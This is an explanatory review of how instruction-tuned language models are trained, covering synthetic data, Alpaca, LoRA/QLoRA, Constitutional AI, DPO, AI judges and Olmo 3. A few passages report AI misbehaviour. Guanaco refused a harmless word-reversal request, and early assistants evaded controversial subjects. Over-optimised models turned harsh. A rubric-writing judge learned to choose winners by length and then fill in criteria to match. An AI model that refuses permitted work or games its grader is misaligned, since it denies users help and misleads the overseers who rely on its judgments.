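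This result doesn't count the computing used to write the data. With its share of that computing included, the SYNTH model required 2,379 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 945 and 1,019 for the other two, although the share shrinks with every further model trained on the same data. The method also depends on a frontier model, because the helper models were trained on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated 133 million tokens in 81,264 calls. It needs relatively little text from that model, since SYNTH contains about 600 tokens for every one that Gemini generated.

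SYNTH models also know little beyond their seed articles. PleIAs asked its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, about 600 Wikipedia topics outside the seed set. The model declined to answer for 67% of them. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 82% for topics in the set. A comparable model trained on web data declined for 7% of the topics and was right 81% of the time. The refusals show that the design worked, but broader knowledge would require many more seed articles.

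### Loss of variety and model collapse

A model trained only on another model's text can miss rare kinds of request by chance. Suppose a model writes 1,000 requests, and each has the correct 1-in-1,000 chance of being of some rare kind. The chance that none of them is of that kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A second model trained only on those requests is unlikely to write any of the rare kind, so they will also be missing from the data it produces for a third. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that as more rare material disappears over several generations, the models end up producing mostly repetitive, high-probability text, a process called model collapse.

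Self-Instruct goes through this loop only once, and the six human-written instructions in each prompt tie it to the seed tasks, but variety can still suffer. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), student models inherit and amplify their teachers' lack of diversity. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS2-Instruct*, found that a version of Self-Instruct adapted to mathematics kept producing the same few kinds of instruction. Their alternative has a model list the concepts of a field, from basic to advanced, and then write questions on each concept at six levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Models trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on Self-Instruct's data.

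The usual protection against collapse is to keep human data in the training set. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as holding a small reserve of real data and adding each synthetic batch to the earlier data instead of replacing the earlier data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the synthetic share must stay below a limit that differs from task to task. The theory is not settled. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews some work showing that accumulating data keeps errors within bounds, while other work finds that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero.

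A developer who wants each model to be better than the last needs more than errors that stay within bounds. Luo and colleagues tested five small models over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote new instructions, and the researchers added them to the human data and retrained the original model on everything. Human data alone raised the average score on four reasoning tests by 0.8 to 1.2 points. Adding instructions generated with Self-Instruct cut the gain to between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the models did not collapse but would have done better without the synthetic data.

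On school math problems, synthetic data made one Llama model better at questions about money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra, where it was weak. A model that writes its own training problems tends to produce ones it can already solve.

The researchers' remedy, KITE, uses a model's mistakes to identify the skills it lacks, then requests exercises in those skills. It also makes unlikely tokens more likely by multiplying each token's probability by its rank raised to a power α. With α at 0.5, the probability of the fourth most likely token doubles relative to that of the first. Finally, KITE has the model answer each new question several times and keeps the questions on which its plausible answers differ moderately. Full agreement suggests that the model has little to learn from a question, and wide disagreement suggests that the question is too hard.

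With KITE, the five models gained 1.8 to 2.1 points, more than with human data alone. One of them kept improving for nine rounds, though by less each time. Finding the weak skills mattered most. Without that step, Llama 3 8B ended slightly below its starting score. The models wrote their own questions, but in every method tested, a stronger outside model, GPT-5 mini, checked and corrected the answers.

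## The Alpaca recipe and what it cost

Wang and colleagues had shown that a language model could write most of its own instruction data, but they tuned GPT-3, whose parameters OpenAI never released. A university group that wanted its own instruction-following model still needed a strong base model it could retrain and a large set of instructions with good answers. By March 2023, students could afford both. In *Alpaca*, published that month, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues announced a model that five Stanford graduate students had made by training such a base model on such a set of instructions.

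### A small base model trained for longer

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, the base model for Alpaca, to academic researchers in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Earlier research had worked out what model size and amount of training text give the best result for a fixed training budget, but it ignored the cost of running the finished model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLaMA* that a smaller model trained for longer can perform as well as a larger one and is cheaper to run. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a model 25 times as large.

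On seven tests of common-sense reasoning, LLaMA 7B either beat GPT-3 or came within four points of it. It was weaker on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary math to law. It scored 35.1%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 25% for random guessing. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, including MMLU, and could run on a single GPU.

LLaMA, like GPT-3, was not instruction-tuned. Touvron and colleagues found that the largest version could already follow basic instructions, and that brief instruction tuning improved this ability and raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. They ran only one such experiment because instruction tuning was not the subject of their paper.

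### How Stanford made the data

The students started with the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct. They prompted text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model trained with full RLHF, with samples of these tasks to generate new instructions and answers. This produced about 52,000 different instructions, each with one answer. Around 40% also had an input, such as an article to summarize.

Stanford's README file for the project lists five changes to Self-Instruct:

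- The teacher was text-davinci-003 instead of plain GPT-3.
- A new prompt stated outright what the instructions should be like. Plain GPT-3 had needed a list to continue, but text-davinci-003 could follow a request.
- Each request asked for 20 instructions at once, which greatly reduced the cost.
- Classification tasks no longer had a separate procedure.
- Each instruction had one worked example. The README gives Self-Instruct's number as two or three, although the dataset that Wang and colleagues described averages about 1.6.

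Some of these changes only simplified the process, but Stanford also gave up the separate procedure for classification tasks, which had kept the labels balanced. Its README describes the new data as much more diverse than Self-Instruct's, based on a preliminary look at the verbs and objects in the instructions.

The students put every training example in the same template, with a sentence introducing the instruction and requesting a suitable response. They then fine-tuned all of LLaMA 7B's parameters to reproduce the teacher's answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They made three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, about 1,200 updates in all, and limited each example to 512 tokens.

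### What the $600 paid for

Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees, or about one cent each. At 20 instructions per request, this took at least 2,600 requests, costing at most about 19 cents each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's standard data-center GPU at the time, for a total of 24 GPU-hours. The students said this would cost under $100 from most cloud providers.

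This sum covers only the last step in making the model. Meta used 82,432 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip to train LLaMA 7B, about 3,400 times as many as Stanford used to tune it. At the same rental price of up to $4.17 an hour, that training would have cost up to $340,000. This figure leaves out experiments and the larger models. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole LLaMA family took 2,048 GPUs about five months.

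The $600 also excludes what OpenAI had spent on text-davinci-003, which gave useful answers because labelers had written demonstrations and ranked outputs. Stanford paid a cent per example to use the results of that work. The figure also leaves out the students' time, the seed tasks that Wang and colleagues had written, and any trial runs. It was the extra cost of making one more instruction-following model once a good base model and a good teacher model existed. That is still the relevant figure for judging who could copy the method, because anyone with access to both models could start from the same point.

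### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

Alpaca's best-known result comes from a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data. The five students on the Alpaca team judged pairs of answers to Self-Instruct's test tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. Taori and colleagues were "quite surprised" that such a small model did so well.

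Alpaca's win rate was therefore 90/179, or 50.3%. With n independent comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error for a rate near one half is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For n = 179 the margin is 7.3 points, so the data are compatible with a true win rate from about 43% to 58%. That rules out a large gap between the models on these tasks and with these judges. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time, and a difference that large would have been obvious here. But the test could easily have missed a five-point advantage for either model. Narrowing the margin to three points would take nearly 1,100 comparisons.

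The evaluation had other limits that more comparisons would not have fixed. The judges had built one of the two models, and although they worked blind, they may have shared a taste in answers. Each task was a single request, so the evaluation didn't test longer conversations. The tasks also came from the same researchers as the seed tasks, which probably helped Alpaca, since it was trained on variations of those seeds. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced a rival model, criticized the test set as too easy, because people struggle to tell good chatbots apart by their answers to it.

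The students who made Alpaca reported that it often made up facts, "even compared to text-davinci-003". When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, the largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. It also produced toxic text and stereotypes, and could write polished misinformation. Alpaca could nearly tie text-davinci-003 in preference while being noticeably less accurate because most of the test tasks asked for competent writing and few depended on an obscure fact. The students had done no safety training, restricted Alpaca to academic research, and soon took down its public demo.

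### Training fewer parameters

Alpaca's training run was cheap, but it needed eight data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, mainly because fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. For every parameter, the computer must store its value, the direction in which to adjust it, and running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each step. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA 65B takes more than 780 GB of memory, or about 12 bytes per parameter.

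Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through. If W₀ is one of these matrices and x is its input, LoRA replaces the output W₀x with:

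h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only B and A. If W₀ is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d. The developer chooses r, called the rank, to be much smaller than d. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original.

In LLaMA 7B, d is 4,096, so a square matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, parameters. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of that number. Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers gives about 4.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.06% of the model's total.

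Training now requires the direction and averages only for those few parameters. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. With a rank of 4, the file holding the changes shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred customized versions of GPT-3 would take up little more space than one. A developer can also add BA to W₀ after training, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

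The frozen parameters still have to fit in memory, and at the usual 16 bits each, those of LLaMA 65B take up 130 GB. QLoRA, a method from Dettmers and colleagues, stores them in 4 bits each. It divides the parameters into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds every number to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. The levels are closest together near zero because a model's parameters mostly cluster there in a bell curve. Storing a scaling factor for each block adds half a bit per parameter. Compressing these factors reduces that to about an eighth of a bit, which saves some 3 GB on the largest model.

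Rounded parameters are too coarse to train, because a small adjustment would usually disappear in the rounding. QLoRA therefore keeps them frozen, converts them briefly back to 16 bits for each calculation, and trains only the LoRA matrices, which stay in 16 bits. LLaMA 65B then fits on one 48 GB GPU. A 33-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB consumer card, where Dettmers and colleagues could tune it in under 12 hours.

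The rounding had almost no effect on quality. Across LLaMA models of four sizes and two instruction datasets, those tuned with QLoRA averaged 53.1% on MMLU, compared with 53.0% for ordinary LoRA. Adapting the usual two matrices per layer was not enough for LLaMA 7B to match full fine-tuning on Alpaca's data, but adapting all the main matrices was. The team could not compare the largest models with full fine-tuning because it needed more hardware than they had. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes QLoRA as a technique that quickly became standard among LLaMA users.

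### Chats, employees and volunteers

The projects that followed Alpaca kept its training method and differed mainly in where they got their examples. LMSYS, a team from several universities, released Vicuna at the end of March 2023. It was trained on about 70,000 conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, a site for sharing exchanges with ChatGPT, so the requests came from real users and the team didn't have to pay for the answers. LMSYS tuned LLaMA on whole conversations of up to 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's limit, and scored the model only on the chatbot's replies. The team cut the training cost from about $500 to $140 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from about $1,000 to $300 for the 13-billion one, by renting spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at any time.

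GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 80 questions. It gave the larger Vicuna a total score equal to 92% of ChatGPT's and rated Vicuna's answers higher than Alpaca's on more than 90% of the questions. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and code.

Databricks, a data software company, first tested whether the base model had to be as good as LLaMA. Its *Hello Dolly* (2023) reported that even a years-old open model showed striking instruction-following behavior after similar tuning. Training this model, the first Dolly, cost under $30, according to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023).

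The next version used no examples from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using their outputs to build competitors. Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write the data instead. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi called the task "a reverse Jeopardy" (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). Staff produced about 15,000 pairs of requests and answers, slightly more than the number of demonstrations OpenAI had used. The pairs covered seven categories taken from the InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming and summarization. Databricks published them under a license that lets anyone reuse them (Willison, 2023). It described the resulting 12-billion-parameter model, Dolly 2.0, as "not a state-of-the-art model" (Databricks, *dolly-v2-12b*).

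Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Each conversation formed a tree. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies, and still others ranked the replies or continued the conversation from them. Writing prompts was so popular that the organizers chose which ones to continue by lottery, and most never received a reply. The organizers used points and leaderboards to encourage volunteers to write replies, which was harder, and a "Trollboard" to help moderators find the worst contributors.

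The data written by unpaid volunteers had its own biases. English and Spanish dominated it, a few very active users wrote a large share of it, and the volunteers who answered a survey were overwhelmingly men. Kilcher and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some people had pasted in machine-written text.

### The same base model with different data

These projects are hard to compare because they used different base models, sizes and training settings. Dettmers and colleagues removed most of those differences by tuning LLaMA on eight datasets with QLoRA. The models they trained on OpenAssistant's data are called Guanaco. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter models. The chat score is the total rating GPT-4 gave a model's answers to Vicuna's 80 questions, as a percentage of the total it gave ChatGPT's answers.

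| Tuning data | Source of the answers | Chat score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.9 |
| OpenAssistant (Guanaco) | Volunteers | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | A model, with crowdworkers choosing | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Self-Instruct | Plain GPT-3 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| Enlarged FLAN collection | Public datasets | 47.0 | 51.4 |

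Chat scores depended heavily on the data. Guanaco's set had only about 9,000 examples, made by following the top-ranked reply at each step of a conversation, and it beat 450,000 examples from FLAN by 43 points. Alpaca's data beat Self-Instruct's by 20 points because it came from a better teacher model. The order is quite different on MMLU, so a good chat score is poor evidence of what a model knows. FLAN's exam-like tasks helped most on MMLU, while most of the other datasets left the score within about two points of the untuned model's. Self-Instruct's data lowered it by more than 13 points.

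The largest Guanaco, with 65 billion parameters, scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's score after 24 hours of training on one GPU. The evidence that the two models were nearly equal is weaker than that figure suggests. The margin of error was 4.4 points, and GPT-4, which graded the answers, gave higher ratings to whichever answer came first. The 65-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's data scored 63% when its answers came second and 78% when they came first, so the researchers averaged the two orders. On Vicuna's questions, both human raters and GPT-4 ranked the largest Guanaco above ChatGPT. On a larger set of 953 questions from OpenAssistant, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher.

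Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot tests of the time did not reliably measure performance. They also searched for failures by hand and found that Guanaco confidently stated wrong facts about an obscure song and refused a harmless request to reverse the words in a sentence.

### Training the base model too

Alpaca's method is even cheaper in 2026. An H100, the successor to the A100, costs about $3 an hour, so 24 GPU-hours cost about $72, and training would take fewer hours on the newer chip. More importantly, an individual can now also afford to train a small base model.

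Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published the code for doing so in October 2025. His *nanochat* (2025) covers the whole process, from splitting text into tokens and pretraining to fine-tuning and a chat window in the browser. Its benchmark is GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. In January 2026, his *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) reported passing GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. He estimates that OpenAI's original run, a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips, cost about $43,000. He attributes the roughly 600-fold saving to better chips, software, training algorithms and data. In March, a different dataset cut the time to about two hours and the cost to $48.

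Others have taken the approach further. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person built in the evenings and trained on rented GPUs. The CORE score combines 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

| Model | Training time | Cost | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 168 hours on 32 TPUs | $43,000 | 0.257 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3 hours on 8 H100s | $73 | 0.259 |
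| nanochat, March 2026 | 2 hours on 8 H100s | $48 | 0.257 |
| nanochat, larger version | 33 hours on 8 H100s | About $1,000 | 0.310 |
| Vergnes' model, September 2026 | 43 hours on 8 B200s | $998 | 0.384 |

These prices are for the successful run only. Karpathy's timing leaves out evaluation, and neither figure includes the experiments that came before.

A $73 model is also a very limited assistant. It can hold a simple conversation and write stories and poems, but Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener, and suggests that users ask it who they are "to see a hallucination". Instruction tuning makes it respond like a chatbot, but its knowledge and reasoning stay at about the level of GPT-2. Karpathy says in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025) that spending $1,000 makes such a model much more coherent and able to solve simple math and coding problems.

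Even LLaMA 7B remains well beyond these budgets. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and by that measure LLaMA 7B took about 27 times as much as Vergnes' model. At the rate Vergnes paid, repeating Meta's run would cost around $27,000, far below the 2023 figure of $340,000 but still 45 times what Stanford spent on Alpaca. Tuning a released base model is still by far the cheaper way to get a useful assistant.

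## Replacing human raters with AI judges and automatic checks

Alpaca copied only the first of InstructGPT's three training steps, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. The other two steps, which used human rankings and reinforcement learning, had improved InstructGPT considerably, but few outsiders could afford them. Between late 2022 and the end of 2023, language models took over much of the ranking from people, and a simpler training method made reinforcement learning optional.

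### Written principles instead of harm labels

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The company's *Constitutional AI* paper kept human judgments of helpfulness but had a model make all judgments of harm using 16 short written principles.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behavior. In one example, the user wanted help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. A program then prompted the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking for those reasons. The program ran this cycle of critique and revision four times per prompt, picking a principle at random each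 time. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

People had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The critiques often contained errors or overstatements, but the revisions were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well without the critique step, but the researchers kept it because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

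The second stage replaces the labeler's ranking with an AI judge's. The tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. The judge, another model, reads both along with one of the principles and answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. The reward model learns to predict the probability that the judge gives each option, such as 70% for option A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Judges that reasoned step by step before choosing were more accurate, but they put nearly all the probability on one option, and assistants trained on their labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited those judges' probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

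The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning followed as usual. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones of similar helpfulness that had been trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favored the new assistant because crowdworkers now had instructions to prefer reasoned refusals to evasive ones, while the older data had rewarded evasion. Over-optimization occurred here too, with assistants that were trained for too long becoming harsh or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

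A short list of principles is easier to examine than tens of thousands of labels, but the researchers concede that automating the judgments could hide how decisions are made. They had chosen the principles ad hoc and thought a larger group should rewrite them.

### Simulated labelers at $6 per thousand judgments

Anthropic still paid people to compare answers for helpfulness. Members of the Alpaca team tested whether a model could make these comparisons too. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), they gave GPT-4 guidelines, examples and pairs of answers to Alpaca's instructions. GPT-4's choices matched those of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%).

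An AI judge and a human rater can have similar agreement rates but make different kinds of mistakes. People's errors are partly random, whereas a single model is likely to repeat the same one. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with one fixed prompt was too consistent to stand in for a group of people. Experiments using its labels could give different results from experiments using human labels, especially on over-optimization. So they built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

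A thousand judgments from this pool cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charged. At that price, 200,000 comparisons, roughly the number in InstructGPT's rankings, would cost $1,200. The researchers then trained models with several methods, once on simulated feedback and once on 10,000 human comparisons. The methods ranked in nearly the same order both times, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical. PPO, the best method, raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%. This LLaMA had been trained on text-davinci-003's outputs, so by this measure, training on preferences made it better than the model it had learned from.

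### Preferences without a reward model

Cheap labels did not make reinforcement learning any easier to run. PPO still needed four networks, and the model had to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal with an ordinary supervised loss. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution to the reward-and-KL-penalty objective:

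π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best possible model, π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

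Apart from the last term, the reward for an answer depends only on how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule, which turns rewards into predicted preferences, uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. Substituting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

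loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The language model π now also serves as the reward model, so minimizing this loss fits the preference data and trains the model in a single step.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35. These numbers are far below zero because any particular long answer is very improbable. Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms in the loss are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, both answers have a log-probability of −38. The preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, and multiplying these changes by β gives implied rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted preference of 62% and a loss of 0.47. The next update is proportional to 1 − 0.62,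 or 0.38, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO needs two networks instead of PPO's four and generates no text during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it at summarizing and answering single requests.

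DPO's drawback is that it learns from a fixed set of pairs. In PPO, the reward model scores the model's current answers, including new kinds of mistakes, even on prompts that nobody has labeled. DPO does not train on those answers unless the developer collects more comparisons. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers. In the example, the loss would be the same if the preferred answer had fallen from −40 to −41 and the rejected one from −35 to −41, even though the model would then be less likely to write the preferred answer than before training.

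Developers soon combined DPO with AI feedback. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains several models' answers to about 64,000 prompts, with GPT-4's ratings of each answer. In October 2023, the AI company Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its developers had fine-tuned an open base model from Mistral on conversations written by ChatGPT, then applied DPO to pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. No human labeler ranked answers for either step, so a small team could reproduce the preference stage almost as easily as Stanford had reproduced the demonstrations.

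### Judges that favor longer answers

AI judges share some weaknesses with human raters and have others of their own. When GPT-4 graded the Guanaco models, it gave higher ratings to whichever answer came first. A common remedy is to have the judge compare the answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer the full reward if it wins in both positions and half if it wins in only one.

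A preference for longer answers is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be better. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in the preference data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Models trained on such pairs became wordy, so for ordinary chat the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

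This filter lowered scores on math tests, where long working helps, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one. The concise model also improved more steadily in later reinforcement learning and ended up performing better. The researchers suspect that it made better use of the tokens allowed for each answer.

Length also distorts evaluations. The 805 test instructions from AlpacaFarm became AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which a GPT-4 model compares each entrant's answers with a reference model's. Developers could raise their models' rankings by making the answers longer. In 2024, the leaderboard's maintainers added a length-controlled win rate. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the models being compared, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then calculate what the win rate would be if the lengths were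 equal. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of winning a comparison (log-odds of 0.41) and its extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds, removing the length effect gives log-odds of −0.09, or a 48% chance of winning.

The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, so it may also remove some credit for useful detail. It does not adjust for a confident tone or neat formatting.

### Rewards that a program can check

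For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or by running code on test cases. The Allen Institute used rewards based on such checks in Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, and coined the method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Many recent recipes combine these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits PPO's reward predictor. The model answers the same question several times, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If three of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.375. Each correct answer then counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

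Problems that a model almost never solves are therefore of little use. Clay and colleagues had shown this with a movie quotation, and they saw the same obstacle with a competition problem about counting pairs of integers. They again tried partial credit, this time using a language model to check each of five intermediate results. Partial credit requires someone to know which steps are useful, and that is much easier for one problem than for thousands.

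A rising test score does not prove that the model learned from the checks. Researchers reported in 2025 that random or incorrect rewards also improved math scores, but only for Alibaba's Qwen models. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the choice of prompts. If a model already tends to answer a narrow set of math questions correctly, random rewards mostly land on correct answers and reinforce them. On a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made the model's word predictions less certain and its overall performance worse. Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards as a control and found that their own base model did not improve. They take this as evidence that the test questions had not leaked into its earlier training data.

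Automatic checks also cover only part of what a user wants. When the Olmo team rewarded a model solely for obeying precise constraints, such as a word limit, it got better at obeying them but worse at general chat. Adding chat prompts scored by an AI judge prevented most of that decline.

### Rubrics for tasks without a right answer

No program can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful. One approach is to write a rubric for each prompt that breaks the question into smaller ones. Rubrics from experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly have models write them.

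Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe a complete version that uses no human preference labels. Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit limits, such as a maximum length, into short programs. During training, a judge model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the answer an overall score out of 10. The reward is:

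R = (s_r + s_c + α × s_g) / (2 + α)

Here s_r is the weighted average of the rubric marks, s_c is the share of program checks passed, s_g is the overall score divided by 10, and α sets how much the overall score counts. If a prompt has no limits that a program can check, s_c drops out and the 2 becomes a 1.

Suppose three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third. Then s_r = (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. If the answer also passes one of two checks and gets 7 out of 10 overall, the reward with α = 1 is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.62.

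Weng and colleagues trained four models on 13,000 prompts, and the models' average scores on five tests rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. AI judges grade three of the tests, so part of the gain could come from learning what such judges rate highly. Programs grade the other two by checking whether answers follow precise instructions, and all four models improved on both, by 2.1 to 12.1 points.

A rubric can also make a judgment look better founded than it is. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write their own criteria, compare two answers on each one and then name a winner. Such a judge can pick the winner by length or style and then fill in the criteria to match. The team trained one with a reward only for naming the winner listed in the dataset. Its accuracy in choosing the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual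 criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The remedy was a second model that is given one criterion at a time and isn't told which answer the judge chose. The judge gets extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matches the second model's, and it also trains with good example rubrics. With both additions, accuracy on the criteria rose to 65.8% and accuracy on the winner to 76.7%. Another language model derived the reference verdicts from written human feedback, so the test is only partly independent of AI judgment.

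### Olmo 3, a complete modern recipe

Most developers publish only parts of their methods, but the Allen Institute released Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished models, so outsiders can follow the whole process. Ettinger and colleagues followed the outline of Tülu 3's training, with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also reused many of Tülu 3's prompts and its method for removing test questions from training data. Their largest reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, has 32 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

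Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.25 million examples, roughly 860,000 of them in math and 670,000 in programming. Many of the chat prompts came from people, including 76,209 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 6,647 from the OpenAssistant volunteers. Other models wrote the answers. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, generated many of the answers for math, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek's R1 generated those for chat and safety. The team removed code that failed its tests, unfinished reasoning, and answers in which a model named another company as its developer.

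For each of 200,000 prompts in the DPO stage, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so nobody had to judge individual answers. In a trial, a 7-billion-parameter model started with an average test score of 70.3. More supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between better and worse answers after it had little left to learn from imitating the better ones.

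Contrast between the preferred and rejected answers also mattered when an AI judge rated them. For Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without visible reasoning, the team updated the UltraFeedback-style method from its earlier models with a newer GPT judge and stronger models writing the answers. The new data worked no better than the old, apparently because all the answers were now good. Results improved once the team included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Combining these judged pairs with the large-versus-small pairs worked best.

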